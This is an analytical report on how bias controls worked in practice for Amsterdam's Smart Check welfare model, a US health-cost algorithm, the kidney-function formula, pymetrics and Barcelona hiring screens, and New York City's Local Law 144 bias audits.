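The city began using the reweighted model on real applications in 2023, but sources differ on the months. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives April to August, as does *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal analysis of risk profiling.

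Çapkurt reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. A staff member then worked through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to send it to an investigator. The city told applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did.

The bias now appeared to have reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations mostly increased, although the model was meant to reduce them, and were barely more likely to uncover a problem than under the old process.

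The training data fairly clearly contributed to the extra flags. Over half of its cases were investigation-worthy, and a model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. The city had set the threshold at a score of 0.56, and a higher one would have reduced the number of flags. Overestimated risk does not explain why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, in which case weights chosen for the old data could have overcorrected.

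Chance could also explain much of the difference between women and men. Suppose half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean that the model wrongly flagged about 14.2% of women and 11.6% of men. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13 times in 100. The city would have needed about 5,400 applicants, more than three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue testing for about 12 months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total to roughly 5,400.

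The pilot therefore established neither that Smart Check was biased against women nor that it was fair, and the city had required assurance of fairness before it would continue. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

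The city's own evaluation was more favourable than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt also reports that the model was better than the manual process at selecting applications worth investigating. Neither the city nor the journalists had a good comparison, however. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old first check, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants. The city could instead have randomly assigned applications to the model or to a caseworker and compared the results.

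### The register entry after the pilot

Amsterdam had published a description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a government website meant to tell residents which algorithms public bodies use. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in the automatic English translation, still includes the claim that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also describes the model as better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating.

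The claim about equal treatment was a fair summary of the tests before the pilot. But the last edit to the entry was in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the project because it couldn't rule out discrimination. The entry lists the algorithm as "out of use" and gives an end date, but it does not mention the pilot's results or the reason for stopping, and it describes the decision on whether to continue as still pending. A resident reading it would reasonably conclude that the city had abandoned a fairer system.

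In October 2023, Amsterdam's audit office reported that the city's rules for managing algorithms gave enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. The city replied after Smart Check's pilot had ended. In that reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), it agreed to keep improving the register and to specify what bias analysis should be done, when, and by whom.

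### Did the controls fail or work?

De Zwart saw the pilot as confirmation that the project was a mistake from the beginning. The city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still could not show that the model was fair. The impact assessments, outside approvals and readable model did not prevent this, and the bias tests on past applications gave a misleadingly good result. An organisation that stopped after those steps, without running a pilot, would have had thorough documentation but would not have known the model's effects.

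The city then tested the model on live applications, looked at the results by group and withdrew it after a few months. Other Dutch authorities took much longer. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency that pays student grants used three simple criteria to select students for checks between 2012 and 2023. It gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived near their parents, which indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The problem went unnoticed for over ten years, and the agency scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

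The comparison favours monitoring, though the two systems differed in other ways. Amsterdam's officials were also under unusual scrutiny, and a city under less pressure might have continued with the system. The officials knew about the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and journalists were already asking for Smart Check's code.

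Monitoring protected future applicants from a model with unknown biases, but it did not make welfare screening fair. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, describes this as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Çapkurt also criticises the alderman's standard, because nobody can rule out bias with certainty. The useful questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce it. A city that answers them before a pilot can work out how many applicants it needs to test.

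### Changing what a health algorithm predicts

Unlike the reweighting in Amsterdam, which left doubtful labels in place, a correction to a US health-care algorithm replaced the label. Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at one large hospital.

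The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Costs are easy to measure and are usually higher for sicker people, but the hospital's Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. Unequal access to care is a likely reason. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

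The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that only compared predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health. Auditors of other systems can miss bias in the same way if they assume that the predicted quantity is the one that matters.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new model to predict costs and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The company that made the algorithm then found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predictions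 of health and cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the measured bias. However, both tests recalculated scores from existing records, so they don't show how many more Black patients joined a programme or whether their health improved. Doctors also helped decide who joined, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions had corrected only a small part of the original bias.

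Amsterdam had no equally obvious replacement for its labels. It could have investigated a random sample of applications, so that caseworkers did not influence whose cases the model learned from. But the investigators might still have judged some groups more harshly, and the city would have had to investigate people it had no reason to suspect.

### Removing race from the kidney-function formula

The second health-care correction has a clearer record of its effect on people. It concerns a clinical formula that anyone can work out with a calculator, not machine learning. Doctors use it to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, based on the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. Until 2021 the standard US formulas also included race. One widely used version, from 2009, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the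 underlying studies had higher creatinine levels on average at the same kidney function.

This adjustment could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor once their estimate falls to 20 or below. If a Black patient's result was 18 before the adjustment, the formula raised it to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so the patient could not start accumulating time until their kidneys got worse. A white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would already have qualified.

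A new formula without race followed in 2021, but its errors still differed between groups. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared both formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The old formula typically overestimated it by 3.7 units in Black people and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black people and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The difference between the groups reversed, as in Amsterdam, and more than doubled. Black patients are now more likely to qualify early than late, while others may qualify slightly later than before. Adding a second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate.

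The organisation that runs the US transplant system banned race-based formulas in 2022. The ban alone did not restore the waiting time that people already on the list had lost, so from January 2023 hospitals had to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment and credit them with the missing time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant, the Associated Press reported in *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant* (2024).

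The credited time is a direct effect of the correction, since nobody would have received it otherwise. Not all of the transplants can be attributed to the correction, because some of those 2,800 people would have received a kidney anyway. The policy changed who received a kidney and when, but it did not increase the number available, so when one candidate moves up the list, others wait longer.

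## Decision records from deployed hiring systems

Companies that sell hiring software keep records of the applicants their models have scored. Researchers can use these records to check a bias control against real decisions, which the résumé-screening experiments could not do. Outsiders rarely see such data, but in 2026 researchers published analyses of two large sets, one from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants for large companies, and the other from Barcelona's public employment agency. In both sets, the results looked fair overall but not for some kinds of job.

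### How pymetrics tested its models for bias

Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each role, at least 50 of the client's current employees also play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish them from other people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who play like the employees. The model doesn't receive anyone's name, race or sex, but it could still favour one group if most of the current employees belong to that group.

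To prevent this, pymetrics tested each model before release on earlier players who had reported their race and sex, typically more than 10,000 of them. It released the model only if every group's impact ratio was at least 0.8. Otherwise, staff looked for a fairer version or abandoned the model.

In 2020 pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit this procedure. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that the auditors read the code and tried but failed to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the employee data. However, they found that the software would let a data scientist release a model without testing it. To prevent that, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer. The auditors considered this reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed. Four of the paper's eight authors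 worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they didn't alter the methods or results.

The audit covered only what happened before release. It did not examine results for real applicants or whether the games predict performance at work. Wilson and colleagues warned that the test group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. They were partly reassured by pymetrics' claim that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

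The company's own researchers later published results for jobs it had screened in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, above the 0.8 threshold, but the standard deviation across jobs was 0.10. If the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have been below the threshold.

A later audit, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), assessed the product under the city's bias-audit law. A summary for applicants, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, states that annual audits by BABL AI ensure "that our hiring tools are legally compliant." An employer considering the software could therefore point to a good deal of outside checking.

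### How pooled figures can hide bias

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Taking all positions together, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This agrees with the company's earlier conclusion that its models pass the four-fifths rule.

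A ratio pooled across jobs can pass even when the ratio for a single job is far too low. The following example uses invented numbers and builds on an illustration by Stanford HAI.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

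The finance model clearly fails the four-fifths rule, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. But the warehouse model slightly favours Black applicants, which hides most of the gap in the pooled figures.

Pooling the two models' decisions can hide a gap even if both models favour white applicants. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants, and the finance model recommends 30% and 20%. The ratios of the Black rate to the white rate are 0.75 and 0.67. If half of the white applicants but four-fifths of the Black applicants apply to the warehouse, where the odds are better for everyone, and the rest apply to finance, the pooled rates are 55% and 52%, a ratio of 0.95.

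US guidance applies the four-fifths rule to each job because the rule is meant to show whether a particular employer's selection process excludes a group. A bank that rejects Black applicants for finance jobs can't defend itself by pointing out that another company hired them for its warehouse. Bana, quoted in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, notes that the employer, not the vendor, is legally exposed. An employer can learn little about its own position from a vendor's average over 156 employers.

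### The results for each position

For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough people of known race to analyse. In 136 of these, the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because some differences will look significant by chance in 772 tests, Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard so that, on average, no more than 5% of the differences it identifies are false alarms. This left 82 positions, or 10.6% of those analysed, of which about four should be false alarms.

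These 82 positions, a tenth of positions, received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. The share is large partly because a given gap is easier to detect when more people apply. It counts every application from a Black applicant to these positions, whether or not the application failed because of bias. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more applications would have been recommended. That is 29% of Black applicants' applications to the 82 positions and 7% of all their applications.

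The researchers also found adverse impact on Asian applicants at 47 positions, which received 14.74% of their applications. Adverse impact by sex alone was less common, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one. However, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women specifically. The 2020 audit had left out combinations of race and sex by agreement with pymetrics.

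Grouping similar jobs together still hid much of the adverse impact. The aggregate ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. Bana, interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, says the study found roughly the pattern in the warehouse and finance example. But only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so few models can have favoured other groups strongly enough to fail the rule. The many positions with small gaps probably did more than those models to dilute the large gaps.

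Testing before release evidently did not guarantee fair results afterwards. One possible reason is the mismatch that Wilson and colleagues warned about. People who apply for an analyst's job at a bank may play the games differently from earlier players of the same race, and a model that scored 0.81 in testing could fall below 0.8 with a slightly different set of applicants. Bana also suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living near the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana acknowledges that the study has no causal evidence for this.

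The control may still have reduced bias. More than 82 positions might have failed without it, but there was no comparison group of untested models to check this against. The records also don't show whether pymetrics' retesting on real applicants identified any of the 82.

### When several employers use the same vendor

An audit of one position can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. pymetrics stored each applicant's results from the games and reused them whenever that person applied for another position within 330 days. Someone who played badly once could therefore be at a disadvantage with several employers.

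In a few cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one would also be rejected by the other. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 such models, but very few applicants encountered the same model at two companies. More often, they encountered different models that relied on the same games and tended to reach the same result.

The researchers compared the share of people rejected from every position they applied to with the share expected if the decisions were independent. On average, the models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rejection rate and decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴). The actual figure was 10%. The observed rate was also significantly higher than the researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate,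 for every number of applications.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendations. 84% of applicants applied to just one position. Many of them presumably also applied for jobs that pymetrics didn't screen, which the records don't cover.

To find out what would happen if people applied more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, which produced usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of these applicants, so nobody was unacceptable to all employers. But people can't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to positions linked to their actual applications through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

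This doesn't prove that using a single vendor caused the extra rejections. Ten human recruiters working independently might all reject a poorly qualified applicant, and the researchers had no measure of applicants' qualifications. They tried to address this using data from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, the share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched the share expected if companies decided independently, which suggests that the correlation is specific to centralised screening.

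The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, so even independent recruiters would agree about them more often. The shared models and reused results show that employers' use of the same vendor can produce repeated rejections, but not how many of the extra rejections it caused.

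Existing bias controls would do little about this problem. An employer can pass an audit of every position even if its model rejects the same people as its competitors' models. Those people may not belong to any group that discrimination law protects.

### What the pymetrics records leave out

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, since they could not count these applicants or analyse positions where too few people reported their race. They are probably right about the totals, but the impact ratio for a position could be too high or too low if the people who reported their race did better or worse in the games than those who didn't.

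Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. If most of the race data that are missing come from employers that didn't allow the question, their absence affects which positions the study covers more than it affects the ratio within each position.

The data also come from many countries. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, although more than half did not give a country. The most common city was London. So for many positions, the four-fifths rule is a useful benchmark but not a legal standard. Even under US law, adverse impact only justifies further inquiry, because an employer can defend a procedure that is necessary for the job.

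Evaluating that defence would require a measure of job performance, which the study lacks. If the games don't predict performance, the models exclude Black applicants for no benefit. Even if they predict it well, another model might be able to do so with a smaller gap. In Smith's interview, Bana recommends that employers let a random group of applicants past screening regardless of their scores, to see whether the people the model rejects would have been good at the job.

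The records include no human decisions about the same applicants. The closest comparison Bommasani and colleagues offer is an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. But that experiment compared similar invented résumés, while the pymetrics study compared real people who may have differed in relevant ways. The 7% and 10.6% figures therefore don't show that recruiters are fairer than the software.

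Finally, Bommasani and colleagues know which applicants were recommended, but not whom the employers interviewed or hired. They treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, which is reasonable when a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average. Some clients also divided applicants into more categories than "recommended" and "not recommended".

Pymetrics could remove confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings, so the study was well protected from the company's interference. The results will be difficult to check, however, because the agreement required the researchers to delete the data when their access ended on 31 December 2025.

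The company has made little public response. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could require the publication to describe any efforts to fix the problems, but the paper mentions none.

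### Barcelona's employment agency

A model produced each recommendation at pymetrics, whereas staff and software choose candidates together at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst turns it into search terms and filters. TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

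Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. If men and women had applied to a single employer in those proportions, the women's impact ratio would have been about 0.93. The shortlists for better-paid and full-time jobs were less balanced:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
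|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, the ratio was 1.010. In 15 of 20 sectors, women also tended to be matched with lower-paid vacancies than men.

These disparities were in who was shortlisted. Men also had an overall advantage at that stage, so an audit of overall shortlisting would have found at least part of the problem. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall results would have missed the disparities, but this is true only of an audit that looked just at hiring, where there was parity. The hiring figures are also incomplete, because the agency doesn't systematically record what employers do with its shortlists.

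The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is just below the 0.8 threshold. The agency would have reached 0.8 by shortlisting 7.56% of women instead of 7.43%, or about 13 more women in every 10,000. According to the audit's test, the gap between women and men is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain that the true ratio is below 0.8. The same candidate can appear in many records, so the data contain less independent information than the same number of records from different candidates would.

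The auditor could not determine where the gaps came from. Nobody could check the analysts' decisions, because they kept no record of their search terms, the filters they used or their reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, so an analyst could have excluded women directly without leaving a trace. The agency could not check the software either, because TalentClue's owner did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or share the results of any fairness tests.

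The data also allow innocent, or at least less direct, explanations. Candidates with higher education were shortlisted about 40% less often than those with only secondary education, perhaps because many vacancies were for junior roles. Women were the majority in several of the better-educated categories, so a preference against overqualified candidates would have disadvantaged women more than men. The agency's data omitted candidates' skills and work experience, which might have settled the question.

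The records contain almost nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data. A group's exclusion won't show up in a ratio if the group is missing from the records.

### Why Barcelona's gender gap narrowed

Between 2017 and 2022, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Galdón-Clavell found no documented retraining of the software or other deliberate intervention, so the drop cannot be attributed to any known control. An agency that had adopted a bias control in those years could easily have presented the same drop as a success.

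Part of the improvement came from a fall in the overall shortlisting rate, from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. If the impact ratio had stayed the same, that fall would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points. The remaining drop to 1.3 points reflects a real change in the relative chances of women and men. Assuming equal numbers of each, the women's impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Possible causes include different candidates, different vacancies, new analysts or an unannounced change to the platform.

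The auditor's position also calls for some caution, because Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and the paper reports Eticas' own audit using its own method. The paper recommends continuous monitoring, which independent evaluators like Eticas could support. The audit was part of an EU-funded research project, and the paper is open about most of its limitations, but no other team has yet confirmed the results.

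Barcelona Activa could learn much more by recording its analysts' searches and decisions. It could then remove the sex and age filters for a randomly chosen half of its vacancies and compare the shortlists.

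## Whether a bias-audit law is obeyed and enforced: New York City

BABL AI audited pymetrics in 2023 under Local Law 144, a New York City law on automated hiring and promotion tools. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software, and it began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Researchers and state officials have since examined whether employers obey the law and whether the city enforces it. No study appears to have measured whether the law made hiring fairer.

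### What employers have to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

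The auditor calculates 23 impact ratios, one for each of the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The scoring rate can miss a large gap if the employer's cut-off is far from the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

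The law sets no pass mark and requires no specific action in response to audit results, as the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, confirms in its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

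Applicants who dislike what they read have little recourse. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one. Many people could therefore avoid the tool only by not applying.

### How an employer can exempt itself

The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the department's rule, this means the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

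Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a formula that gives 40% of the weight to the software's score, 35% to a recruiter's rating and 25% to a work sample. The law applies because the score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer changes the first two weights to 37.5% each, that is no longer true, so the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply, even though the ranking would hardly change. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers can use identical software and have different duties. Outsiders can't see how either employer weighs the score.

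A law like this needs some limit because employers use software for many small hiring tasks. But Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, found that the limit was controversial from the start. They analysed 46 public comments on a draft of the rule and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Civil society groups often wanted the city to delete the phrase "substantially assist", because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

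### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

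These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no report might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its report on a page they missed. It might have sent its notices by email. It might also be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

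No reliable data show how many of the 267 employers had a tool covered by the law. If 20% did, about 53 owed a report, and 14 reports would mean that roughly a quarter complied. If only 6% did, about 16 owed a report and nearly all of them complied. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. But later searches also found few reports. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched periodically from July 2023 until late 2024 and found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, some of them software vendors that the law doesn't require to publish one. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one.

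The existing audit reports are hard to find and use. The city keeps no central collection, and students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of an employer's website. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

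### Why the published results may be a favourable selection

The employers in the Cornell study had posted 13 different reports, since some shared the same one. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. The reports may not be typical of the tools employers use, though, because employers have a strong reason to withhold bad results.

A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low ratio on a company's website as evidence against the company. Wright and colleagues calculate that failing to comply with Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise a client that publishing is riskier than not publishing. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most,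 violate the four-fifths rule.

Selective publication could easily produce the observed pattern. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half of the tools fail the rule. If 20 of the 50 employers whose tools pass publish their audits, but only 2 of the 50 whose tools fail do, 91% of the published audits show a pass.

There is little direct evidence that this happened. Wright and colleagues identified one employer that had removed its report before their study began. A copy archived by others showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer may simply have stopped using the tool. The auditors' remarks about the wider market are only impressions. Employers with bad results might also have fixed or replaced their tools before publishing, which would be a success for the law but would leave the same favourable set of reports.

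Gerchick and colleagues' 44 reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and job, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is much higher than the Cornell study's 9 in 386, but most of the difference could come from counting audits rather than individual ratios. If each ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 23 ratios would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one such ratio.

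Chance also produces low ratios, because the rule compares every group with whichever group did best. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that choosing the comparison group after seeing the data ruins the statistics. If a perfectly fair tool selects half of all applicants, and each of the 14 combinations of race and sex has 30 applicants, the luckiest group will typically have a selection rate of about 65%, and the other groups' ratios will average about 0.75. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes some false alarms, but it wouldn't help in this example because each group is about 7% of the total. The 53% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how many tools are biased, just as the 386 ratios don't prove that tools are fair.

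### What the audits measured

An employer's audit may contain very little of the employer's own data. The law lets employers rely on an audit that pools results from many users of the same tool, provided they contributed data or are using the tool for the first time. The other users may be hiring for quite different jobs. Pooling can conceal adverse impact at individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed, and readers of these audits usually can't tell how much pooling took place. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included results from the same underlying analyses.

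If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores make every group appear to do about equally well, apart from chance, however the tool treats real people. Such an audit
meets the requirement to have one but provides no information about the tool's bias.

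Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing which real data to use. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of a client's dataset that "would give stellar results". The department's guide sets no specific requirement for which historical data to use, though it says the audit should explain any limits on the data, such as covering only one region or period.

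Some problems look more like carelessness. Audits must include the date when the employer began using the tool, but 86% left it out. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rule requires.

### When applicants' race and sex are unknown

Auditors can calculate a group's selection rate only from applicants whose race and sex they know. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to leave applicants with missing information out of the calculation and report how many there were.

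To find out how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and were rejected, and highest if all *x* belong to it and were selected:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

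Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, so the published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. Another 60 applicants didn't give their race. If they are all Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants is 45/160, or 28%, and the ratio is 0.56. If they are all Black but the tool selected them, the ratio is 1.31. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31.

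Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That figure is very pessimistic, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 20 of the 60 unknown applicants would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.75, which still assumes that the tool rejected all 20. These calculations can identify the ratios that are uncertain because of missing data, but they can't establish which tools are biased.

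The city forbids auditors to guess people's race or sex when that data is missing. According to Groves and colleagues, some guessed anyway, often from people's names. One client with no data on sex assumed that its applicants were half men and half women because the US population is. Other clients argued that they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect such data.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

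The rule excludes as an auditor anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The auditor's client can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Groves and colleagues heard that, despite the rule, some employers had given early audits to another department of the same company because they considered it independent enough.

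The auditors disagreed about whether they should also give advice. Some helped clients prepare for the audit or reduce the bias it found. Others considered this incompatible with auditing, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The comparison is a good one, since an auditor who hopes to sell consulting to a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it. But one auditor said that working closely with clients to improve their data was the only way to do a proper audit. A ban on advice could also remove the person best placed to help an employer reduce bias, which the law doesn't require anyone to do.

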